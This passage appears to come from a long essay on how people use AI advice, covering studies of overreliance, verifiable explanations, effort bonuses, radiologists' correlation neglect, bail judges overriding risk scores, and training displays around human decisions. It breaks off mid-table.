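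These experiments don't contradict the pattern that Berger and colleagues found, because their AI gave no explanations. But they show that feedback alone may not be enough, even for professionals who see the outcome within seconds. Loan officers get worse feedback, since they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

### Why accepting bad advice can be reasonable

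Someone who could catch the machine's mistakes may still decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula, building on earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. Let P_M be the chance that the machine is right about a case, and P_H the chance that the person would be right if she worked it out herself. A right answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. Accepting the advice is worth

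P_M × γ − (1 − P_M) × β

and working it out is worth

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Comparing the two, she does better by accepting whenever

P_M ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and she values the effort at 1 penny, the last term is 1/6. She should then accept advice from a machine that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is. That counts as overreliance and may be expensive for her employer, but it isn't a mistake given her own payoffs. Telling her more about the model won't change her choice unless it changes one of these quantities.

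A designer can therefore make mistakes easier to spot, pay people for the effort, require it, or help people judge P_M for the case in front of them.

### Making an answer cheaper to check than to work out

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested the first option by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

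Fok and Weld describe a similar task in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). An AI states whether a maze has a way out and highlights the route. A person can then check the answer by following the route to see whether it crosses a wall, where otherwise she would have to solve the maze herself.

The formula helps to show why this works. Suppose the machine is right about 70% of mazes and a person working alone is right about 90%, but solving a maze takes her effort worth 3 pence. If she is paid 6 pence for each right answer, she earns 4.2 pence per maze by accepting all the machine's answers and 2.4 pence, after subtracting effort, by solving every maze herself, so she accepts. Now suppose the highlighted route lets her catch every wrong answer for effort worth half a penny. If she checks each answer and solves only the mazes where the check fails, she earns 4.42 pence per maze and gets 97%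 right. If checking took effort worth a penny, she would earn only 3.92 pence and would go back to accepting everything.

Fok and Weld generalise from such cases, arguing that explanations produce complementarity only to the extent that they let a person verify the machine's answer. They compare this with mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. By their argument, an explanation's faithfulness to the machine's reasoning is largely irrelevant to the decision, because a route through a maze, for example, is valid or invalid however the machine found it.

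As evidence, they list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, including the mazes and trivia questions that came with supporting text, the explanation allowed verification, and all five showed complementarity. In the other 24, the explanation didn't allow verification, and only three showed complementarity. People in those three also achieved it with just the machine's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

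The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were known. They acknowledge that whether an explanation "enables verification" is often a matter of degree, and it's easier to decide that it does when you already know the explanation helped. Their rule would be more convincing if someone used it to predict the results of new experiments.

The rule suggests that explanations will be of limited help in lending. Nobody can verify today that an applicant will repay over the next two years, and a list of the features that raised his score doesn't change that. The loan officer can, however, verify the facts behind the prediction. If the explanation includes a missed payment, a link to the payment record lets her confirm it in seconds. This can expose a wrong input, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from correct inputs.

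Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability matters only where an explanation directly reveals the state of the world, as the highlighted route does. An explanation that doesn't help people verify an answer might still improve decisions by correcting some other shortcoming, but the designer has to know what that shortcoming is. The explanations of logic questions that worked well for Cohen and colleagues are consistent with both accounts, because readers could check each step against the question.

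### Paying people to think

If overreliance comes from effort that doesn't pay, an employer could pay for the effort. In the formula, a bonus θ for working out a case correctly without the machine changes the condition for accepting to

P_M ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

If θ equals λ / P_H, the last term disappears, and the person accepts only when the machine is at least as likely to be right as she is.

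Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photos into 16 categories. For each photo, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photo themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 3 more if they had classified the photo themselves. A third earned 3 pence per right answer, plus 6 more if they had classified the photo themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

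| | No bonus | Bonus on every photo | Bonus on low-confidence photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photos finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but some participants cheated by choosing to "work it out" and then entering the AI's answer. This happened in 45% of cases when every photo carried a bonus, 32% when only some did and 17% when none did.

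The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The paper reports highly significant differences, but they amount to about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be far from significant in an ordinary test with 60 people per group. The analysis seems to weight the data as though there were thousands of participants. The most promising result, a rise from 49.9% to 57.3% on photos where people usually beat the AI, is also too small to establish with groups of this size.

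The group with targeted bonuses also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photos finished gives roughly 15 right answers in five minutes, compared with 16 for the group with no bonus and 17 for the group with a bonus on every photo. An employer who pays for careful thought should expect fewer decisions per hour, and each decision has to improve enough to make up for the lower number.

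### Asking for a decision first

An employer can also require people to make the effort. A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people changed ingredients to make meals healthier. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait for the suggestion, and a third group had to click to see it.

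Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and its explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, so a bank that introduced the designs might see the biggest improvement in officers who were already careful.

Deciding before seeing the machine's advice can protect people from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. This may be why seeing the formula did no apparent harm in the apartment experiment where people first set their own prices. But a first decision helps only if it contains something the machine's advice lacks. When people do no better than chance without help, as with fake hotel reviews, their first decision adds nothing useful, and they may then stick with a bad answer because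 it is their own.

If an officer handles 30 applications a day and spends four minutes forming a first opinion on each, the requirement takes two hours a day. A bank could limit the requirement to applications close to the threshold, where a different judgement is most likely to change the decision.

### Sources and contradictions in answers from language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Liao and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

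Like the route through the maze, a source can make an answer easier to check. If a loan memo states that the applicant's income is £45,000 and links to his payslip, the officer can check the claim without reading the whole file. This works only if she opens the link and the payslip supports the claim. A reference that merely looks official could instead lead her to accept the claim without checking it.

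Contradictions are harder to use deliberately, because developers don't want a system to write bad explanations. But they can ask a model the same question several times and show the loan officer where the answers disagree. If three drafts of a memo give different reasons for refusing the loan, she has good grounds to review the case herself. Agreement between the drafts is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

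### The machine's record on similar cases

The last option is to tell people how far to trust the model on each case. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several ways of doing this with 272 participants, who judged from census records whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, with feedback after each. The model predicted 32 of the 40 correctly.

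The researchers measured the model's record on similar cases by training a decision tree to predict the model's errors. The tree sorted people into small groups, and participants saw how often the model had been right about the current person's group.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
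| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the 80% figure and the AI's record on similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than the group with no AI, and their averages were slightly higher than the model's 80%. However, the researchers recruited the group with no AI separately and randomly assigned people only among the other four. Compared with seeing only the prediction, also seeing confidence added 3.5 points and also seeing the record added 2.5. Given how much scores varied, the first difference is borderline and the second could easily be chance.

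The researchers also chose the model's eight mistakes so that its confidence and its record were both low in four of them, which gave a useful warning, and both high in the other four, which was misleading. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the record cut the odds of following a wrong prediction by about 45% when the record was low, but nearly doubled them when it was high. Seeing the model's confidence cut the odds by about 40% when confidence was low and almost tripled them when it was high. The effects of showing confidence and showing the record did not differ significantly.

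*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article by the same team for doctors, describes a study of 272 participants that appears to be the same experiment. It states that the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results support this only when the record is compared with showing the AI's confidence, and even that difference could be due to chance. Compared with showing the prediction alone, the record made people more likely to accept the AI's confident mistakes. The participants were also members of the public judging incomes, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about doctors.

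A record is therefore useful only to the extent that it separates good predictions from bad ones. The tree that produced this one was right only 66% of the time about whether the model had made a mistake. A designer can measure this before showing the record by checking how often it was high in past cases where the prediction was wrong. A bank's record may also be misleading for the kind of applicant the bank usually refuses, since few of them become borrowers.

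### Choosing for a particular task

A designer who has to decide what to put on the screen could proceed as follows.

1. **Compare people and the machine on the same past cases.** If the machine is much better and people have no private information, an explanation is unlikely to make the two together better than the machine. Where the law still requires a person, the aim should be to help her accept good advice quickly and recognise the exceptions.
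2. **Ask whether she can check the answer now, for less effort than working it out.** If so, show what she needs for the check, such as the route, the passage in the source or the payment record. A list of feature credits is no substitute.
3. **If she can't check it, show how reliable the prediction is.** The model's confidence is usually the cheapest option. Use its record on similar cases instead if that does better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.
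4. **Find out how soon outcomes arrive.** If they arrive within days, show them next to the original explanation, and include cases where people went against the advice. If they take years, as with loans, let officers practise on old applications whose outcomes the bank already knows.
5. **Match the effort to the time available.** An officer with 20 minutes can record her own decision before seeing the advice, at least on close cases. A doctor with 30 seconds can't, and a single warning on unusual patients will probably do more for her than an explanation on every patient.
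6. **Reward good decisions before adding a bonus for effort.** If staff earn the same whether they are right or wrong, start there. If a bonus for independent work still seems necessary, limit it to cases where the machine is unsure, and look for people who copy its answer to collect the money.
7. **Test the result against the plain prediction.** The average gain from adding an explanation is so small that a designer should assume hers adds nothing until a trial shows otherwise.

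## Why explanations leave systematic human errors in place

Adding an explanation to a prediction improves decisions very little on average. Part of the reason is that developers choose the model f and the explanation e without considering h, the process by which a person turns what she sees into an action. If h contains a predictable error, the error carries over into her decision unless the explanation happens to change it.

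### A doctor who underestimates one group

Suppose a doctor treats patients when she estimates their risk of a disease at 0.5 or more, which is the right threshold. Her estimates are right on average for most patients but 0.2 too low for those under 40. The hospital gives her a machine's estimate, which is *calibrated*, so that, for example, 58% of the patients it puts at 0.58 have the disease. She averages the machine's estimate with her own.

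One patient under 40 has a risk of 0.58. The doctor's estimate is 0.38, the machine's is 0.58 and the average is 0.48, so she doesn't treat him. In general, if a patient in this group has a risk of r, her belief will be

(r − 0.2)/2 + r/2 = r − 0.1

She therefore treats only those with a risk of at least 0.6, and everyone in the group between 0.5 and 0.6 goes untreated.

The machine's prediction still helps her. Without it, she would have left patients with risks up to 0.7 untreated. If treating a patient has value r and leaving him untreated has value 0.5, as in the biopsy example, and risks are spread evenly, the prediction reduces the loss caused by her error by three quarters.

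Now the hospital adds a perfectly faithful explanation, which shows that breathlessness and a blood test contributed most to the model's prediction. The doctor finds it reasonable. If she still estimates and averages as before, her belief remains 0.48. Shortening the explanation won't help, and neither will retraining the model, because its prediction was already right.

The explanation could help by persuading her to rely more on the machine. If she gives the machine a weight of w, her belief is r − 0.2 × (1 − w), so she would treat this patient if w were at least 0.6. But to treat the whole group correctly, she would have to give the machine all the weight and ignore what she learned from examining the patient.

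The hospital could also show her 0.78 instead of 0.58. The average would then be 0.58 and she would treat him, but the hospital would have misstated the risk, and she might repeat the false figure to the patient. A colleague who averages the same way but doesn't share her error would arrive at an estimate 0.1 too high, and would treat everyone in the group with a risk above 0.4. She would do the same if she corrected her own estimates.

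A more honest solution is to tell her that her estimates for patients under 40 have been 0.2 too low. If she adds 0.2 to her estimate for this patient, it matches the model's estimate of 0.58 and she treats him. But the size of her error is information about her judgment, h, and no method for explaining the model, f, can produce it.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Real people don't average as neatly as this doctor, but researchers have measured how they combine a machine's estimates with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists also saw the machine's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.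 Some radiologists read the same patients with and without the machine. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

The machine, a model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved theirs about 18% closer to it but did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their errors by 4%. The machine's estimates helped when they gave high confidence that an abnormality was absent and did harm when they were uncertain. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with more information, so the radiologists must have misused the estimates.

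To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula that uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability:

log-odds of final belief = b × machine's evidence + d × log-odds of own belief

The machine's evidence is how much its estimate should change the odds. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both this evidence (b = 1) and their own view (d = 1). The radiologists' values were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the machine far too little weight. The researchers call this *automation neglect*. They prove that if people give their own view full weight, automation neglect alone can't make the machine's advice harmful, because people still move in the right direction, but not far enough.

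The harm arose because the radiologists also treated the machine's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A common form of this mistake is *correlation neglect*. Suppose a disease affects half of a group of patients, and a certain shadow is three times as common in those who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the risk at 75%. If a machine that has used only the shadow also gives 75%, she has learned nothing. But if she treats that estimate as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds by three again and arrive at 90%.

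This error can even move people's estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist estimates one patient's probability of having it at 0.40, while the machine estimates 0.30. With the fitted weights, she ends up at 0.50, higher than either estimate. She takes 0.30 as evidence for the disease because it is three times the usual rate, but her own estimate already reflected much of that evidence. If the machine usually gives about 0.45 to patients who look like this to her, its 0.30 is a reason to lower her estimate.

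Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists who make this mistake would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, seeing the machine's estimate increased their average error by 0.042. In another 25.1%, they would move in the right direction without going too far, and their error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, they would move in the right direction but might overshoot, and their error rose by 0.032. These effects almost cancel out, so average accuracy barely changed.

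The radiologists saw only probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test whether explanations would have helped. A heatmap might show a radiologist that the machine relied on a shadow she had already counted. But the radiologists counted the same evidence twice even though the researchers had told them that the machine used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 examples of its output.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put the problem in general terms:

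benefit of the machine's advice = value of its new information − loss from misusing it

New information is what the machine adds to what a person already knows. An explanation adds none if that person can already see all the model's inputs, so it can help only by reducing the loss from misuse.

In a model of correlation neglect, the effect of a machine's advice depends on how much its information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, even people who ignore the overlap benefit from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes their decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. With a lot of overlap, the best choice is always the person alone or the machine alone. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the radiologists they studied, calculating that the best policy would assign most cases either to the machine or to a radiologist who doesn't see its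 estimate.

### Learning about the machine without using it differently

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested whether telling people about an AI model changes how they use it. They asked 377 people to look at 160 photos of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. After each estimate, participants saw the model's recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. One group learned how developers had trained the model, how accurate it was, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21, while the other group learned nothing about it.

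The AI was right 76% of the time and people's first estimates were right 61% of the time, but people left their estimates unchanged in 78.6% of cases. The group that knew about the model gave its recommendations no more weight than the other group did. This is fairly direct evidence that people can receive accurate information about a model without using its advice differently. However, the information was about the model in general, and explanations of individual recommendations might have worked better.

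One of the formulas that fit the average responses best resembles the doctor's averaging. After an "Over 21" recommendation, people who had started below 0.68 moved to

0.59 × first estimate + 0.41 × 0.68

People with higher first estimates didn't change them. Someone who starts with a 0.30 probability that a person is at least 21 moves, on average, to about 0.46 and still thinks the person is probably under 21. The recommendation changes her mind only if her first estimate was at least about 0.38. People varied a good deal around this average, and a different formula fitted about a third of them better.

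Explanations of individual cases did not remove a similar pattern among tutors. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. A GPT-4 model gave advice that was right 80% of the time. The tutors often overrode correct advice and were right 71.2% of the time overall, compared with 74.7% for the public.

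Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time if they saw only the advice and 75% if they also saw written reasons. Tutors working alone got 52% of these cases wrong, which means many of the cases were hard even without bad advice. Overall, the reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, and they raised the tutors' average time per case from about six seconds to ten.

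### Judges who overrule a readable score

Most bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city overruled a model badly even though they could read it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how these judges used a points table that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest before trial. The judges had training in the points system, and for each defendant they saw two scores from 1 to 6, the facts behind them, and a recommendation to release or detain.

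Judges differ in how many people they want to release, and a lenient judge isn't necessarily a bad predictor. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those of using the score to release the same share of defendants. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, that means releasing the 80% with the lowest scores.

Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers therefore estimated the missing outcomes from the misconduct rates among defendants whom different judges released.

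On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the score. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% who beat the score were only about six of the 62 judges in the sample. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls the evidence about better judges suggestive because the sample was so small.

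The weaker judges' mistakes followed patterns. They gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they also detained more low-risk defendants for a time, with no detectable change in misconduct. An explanation of the next defendant's score can't correct that reaction, because the other defendant's crime isn't an input to the score.

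The study has no comparison group with an unreadable score, so it cannot rule out that readability prevented some mistakes. It shows that judges can still make serious errors when they have a readable model, training and full access to the inputs. Some judges may have had goals other than preventing misconduct, although the law forbids this at the bail stage. This explanation is less likely because the results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants.

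Other goals matter more at sentencing. Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

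Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, who have high risk scores because age is a strong predictor of crime. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points.

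This departure is systematic but not necessarily a mistake. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who knows that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend may still think prison is wrong for him. An explanation showing that his age raised the score might make her even more lenient. That would make her decision worse as measured by reoffending, but the explanation would have helped her apply her own standards.

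Stevenson and Doleac also found a pattern that is harder to defend. In the courts where scores seemed to have the most influence, racial disparities increased, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

Incentives also affect what judges do with a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's results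 fit the idea that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because she can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge worried about blame may already understand the score, so a better explanation won't remove the worry.

### Whether people resist because they lose control

The argument so far supports Hilgard and colleagues' claim that explained predictions can't adapt to how people use them. They also claimed that people who only audit a machine's predictions lose their sense of agency and start going against its advice.

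Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues documented *algorithm aversion* in 2015. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its later forecasts, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that members of the public gave an algorithm's advice more weight than equivalent advice from a person, the opposite tendency, which is called *algorithm appreciation*. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises both findings and research on people who defer to algorithms too much.

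Aversion and appreciation may be compatible, since people could start out trusting an algorithm and lose confidence when they see it fail. Neither finding is really about agency, but a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they can adjust them.

That supports giving people some control, but most people who receive explained predictions already have it. The bail judges could overrule the score, and most made worse decisions when they did. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

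People can also underuse advice without resenting it. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the machine was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Yet on average they gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have.

Hilgard and colleagues also predicted that performance would decline over time. Virginia's judges did appear to use the risk scores less over the years. Stevenson and Doleac took this as a sign that judges didn't find the scores useful, a simpler explanation than lost agency. The claim about agency may be true in some workplaces, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for systematic errors.

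### What explanations can still correct

Seeing a model's reasons can help a doctor catch its mistakes only if she also has some knowledge of the right answer, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. A method such as LIME or SHAP derives its explanation from the model, so the explanation can help her predict what the model will do, but her knowledge of the right answer has to come from elsewhere.

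On a yes-or-no question, anyone who knows that the model's answer is wrong also knows the right answer. So if an explanation could reveal mistakes to someone with no knowledge of the subject, the model would contain the information needed to correct its answer. Chen and colleagues assume that the model lacks this information, because its prediction is the best it can make from the case.

The person adds *intuition* about the task, which here includes expert knowledge. Suppose a model predicts prostate cancer from a scan, and a heatmap highlights an area outside the prostate. Someone with no medical training learns only which part of the scan the model relied on. A doctor who knows where the prostate is can see that the highlighted area is outside it, and so has a reason to doubt the prediction.

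Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled the explanations and how much people could use their intuitions. People agreed with the predictions more often when they couldn't use their intuitions, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. They present these results as supporting evidence, since the experiments don't test their theorems directly.

But the doctor checks explanations against her intuition, which may be the source of the systematic error. Suppose she underestimates risk in patients under 40 because she thinks breathlessness at that age is usually anxiety. When the explanation shows that breathlessness raised the machine's estimate, she may decide that the machine is wrong. If she then gives its estimate 30% of the weight instead of half, her estimate for the patient at 0.58 risk falls from 0.48 to 0.44, and she will leave patients in this group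 untreated up to a risk of 0.64.

The same explanation could also lead her to wonder why breathlessness counts for so much and look at the evidence again. If she concludes that she has been dismissing a real symptom, her own estimates will improve, even for patients the machine never assesses. But an explanation can teach her this way only if she notices the disagreement and finds out whether she or the machine is right. Even immediate feedback doesn't always correct a mistake, as shown by the physicians who kept believing a wrong label.

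Another reply is that explanations prompt people to use their private information. If a doctor sees that the machine relied only on the X-ray, she may remember to consider the patient's persistent cough. Such information can be valuable, as clinical history did make the radiologists more accurate. But people also have to recognise which private information matters. In a survey of the bail judges, those who beat the score said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Prompting every judge to consider what the score leaves out might help the six or so who do this well, but encourage the rest to make more bad overrides.

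Explanations also help developers find errors in a model, as they did with the asthma patients. That is a good reason to produce them, but correcting those errors improves f, and in the doctor's case there was nothing wrong with f.

An explanation can take people's decisions into account, however. Guo and colleagues designed a version of SHAP to show what people's own decisions miss. But it uses decisions that people have already made and doesn't learn how they respond to the explanation itself. Like the human-complementary value it is based on, it could also miss a bias such as the doctor's.

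### Telling people about their own errors

Some evidence suggests that people who know how accurate they are make better use of a machine. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on the 227 radiologists and measured the gap between each one's average confidence and accuracy. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate without the machine, those with a smaller gap gained more from using it. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that telling the others about their gap would have helped them.

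However, one small study suggests that a model's advice can sometimes make people better judges of their own reliability. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports on 11 radiologists who read scans with and without a model's support. Only two of them had confidence that matched their accuracy well on both of the study's measures without support, compared with eight with support.

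A hospital that wanted to tell the doctor about her error would first have to measure it. She would need to record her own estimate before seeing the machine's, because a later estimate would reflect both. The hospital would then compare her estimates with the proportion of patients who turned out to have the disease. With 25 patients under 40, chance alone could easily produce a difference of almost 0.2, so a sample that size would barely be enough to detect her error. Detecting an error of 0.05 would take about 400 patients. The hospital would also have to find out whether the patients she left untreated had the disease, which it might never learn unless it tested them.

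## Training the advice on the decisions people make with it

Hilgard and colleagues propose training whatever appears on the screen by measuring how well people decide after seeing it. If people make a predictable mistake, such as a doctor underestimating risk in younger patients, the training can adjust the display to offset it. This can happen without anyone finding the mistake and putting it into words, which a hospital would have to do before it could tell the doctor about it.

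### Replacing the end of the model with a person

A neural network for loans first converts an application into an intermediate set of numbers, called a *representation*. Its last layers convert those numbers into a prediction. Hilgard and colleagues keep the first part and put a person in place of the last layers. Write φ for the first part and θ for the adjustable numbers inside it. A fixed program turns φ's output into something a person can look at, such as a chart. The training then looks for the θ that minimises

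sum over past cases i of ℓ(yᵢ, h(φ(xᵢ)))

As before, h is the person's decision process and ℓ is the loss from her action.

To train a network, developers have to calculate how a slight change in θ would change the loss, and nobody can calculate that for a person. The researchers therefore train a second network, ĥ, to imitate people's decisions, and use it in the calculation. The procedure is:

1. Take a sample of past cases and produce a display for each with the current φ.
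2. Show the displays to people and record what they decide.
3. Fit ĥ to predict those decisions.
4. Hold ĥ fixed and adjust φ so that the decisions ĥ predicts have the lowest loss.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new displays.

Step 3 trains the stand-in, ĥ, to reproduce people's decisions, including their mistakes, while step 4 trains φ to lead people to decisions that turn out right. If loan officers are too lenient on small loans, ĥ will reproduce that leniency. Step 4 will then change how φ presents small loans until the predicted approvals match the repayments more closely.

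ĥ doesn't have to be a good model of people in general. It only has to show which small changes to the current displays would help, because the next round collects fresh decisions on the new ones.

### Scatterplots and faces

The first experiment used clouds of 40 points in three dimensions. Each cloud forms an X or an O when seen from the right direction, but looks like a jumble from most others. φ set the viewing direction. Twelve computer science students labelled 15 plots per round, without seeing any predictions or learning whether their labels were right. Their accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, and nine of them reached 100%.

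A classifier can be fully accurate from a direction that people find unreadable, so training for machine accuracy would not have favored a more readable one. However, no comparison group kept seeing plots as bad as the first ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The program also stopped when a student got a whole round right, which may inflate the final figure.

The second experiment used about 6,000 decisions by online workers on real loans from LendingClub. Alongside the main facts of each application, workers saw a face representing a computer assistant. The training controlled how the face looked, including how happy, trustworthy or old it seemed. Nobody told the workers how to read it. In the first round, when the faces were arbitrary, workers did worse than people with no advice. By the sixth round they were right 69% of the time, compared with 57.5% without advice,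 70% with a plain predicted probability and 73% for the machine alone.

The faces conveyed useful advice, but after six rounds of training they did no better than a number. Hilgard and colleagues did not expect them to, since online workers know little about lending and tend to follow predictions, which leaves little for the method to add. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but these results still give a bank no reason to prefer the method to a plain prediction.

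The workers used the faces differently from a number. In the face group, 83% reported using the data at least as much as the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw a probability. The faces also conveyed more than the predicted decision, since accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled them among applicants for whom ĥ predicted the same decision. These results fit the claim that people keep more agency when a machine reframes a problem for them, although the evidence rests partly on self-reports.

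### A simulated emergency room

The third experiment tested whether training can account for information that only the decision maker has. It used a simulated doctor instead of human participants. The doctor judged emergency patients using a machine's score based on diabetes, heart disease, race and income. The doctor also knew how long the patient's condition had progressed before arrival, on a scale from 0 to 3, which the machine's score did not include. The true risk was the sum of this delay, one point for diabetes and one for heart disease. A total above 3 counted as high risk.

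Race and income had no effect of their own on risk, but they were correlated with delay. A model trained only for accuracy therefore uses them as a substitute for the missing information on delay, which can interfere with the doctor's own adjustment. Suppose a patient has both diseases, and his race and income suggest a delay of 1. The standard score is about 3, but if his real delay is 2, his true risk is 4. A doctor who thinks the score already covers delay will leave it at 3 and fail to identify him as high-risk. If she always adds the delay instead, she will identify him correctly, but she will also raise a similar patient with a delay of 1 from 3 to 4 and wrongly call that patient high-risk.

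If the score drops race and income, both patients start at 2. Adding the delay gives 4 and 3, both correct. Training produced this solution by itself for a doctor who becomes less likely to add the delay as the score puts more weight on race or income.

| How the simulated doctor uses the delay | With the standard model | With the model trained around her |
|---|---|---|
| Adds it less often if race or income has a large weight | 89.4% | 100% |
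| The same, but only distinguishes short from long delays | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Never adds it | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Always adds it | 67.4% | 100% |

The standard model alone was right 89.0% of the time. The proxies therefore helped the model when it worked alone but were a hindrance once somebody had the real information.

The perfect scores depend on the simulation's design. The researchers wrote the rules for the patients' risk and the doctor's behaviour, and gave ĥ a form that suited both. They did not supply the delay in training, but it could be recovered by subtracting the two diseases from the outcome. In a real hospital, the outcome also depends on luck and treatment, so the same subtraction would give a much noisier estimate. No real doctors took part, and it is still unknown whether doctors respond to a score's weights in this way.

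### Finding cases that people consider similar

Other researchers train on a narrower kind of human judgement, which is how similar two cases look. A program that shows a doctor similar past cases usually measures similarity by the model's internal representation, and X-rays that are close by that measure may look quite different to her.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, asked online workers which of two images looked more like a third. They then trained one network to do two things at once, by minimising

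λ × classification loss + (1 − λ) × sum of max(d(r, p) − d(r, n) + 1, 0)

Here r is the third image, p is the one people chose as more similar to it, n is the other, and d is the distance between two images in the network's representation. The second part is zero when p is closer to r than n is by at least 1. The researchers set λ to 0.5. They collected 4,000 judgements for telling butterflies from moths and 2,000 for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays.

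Other workers then classified new images. For each one they saw an example from each class but no prediction.

| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Closest by the standard network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
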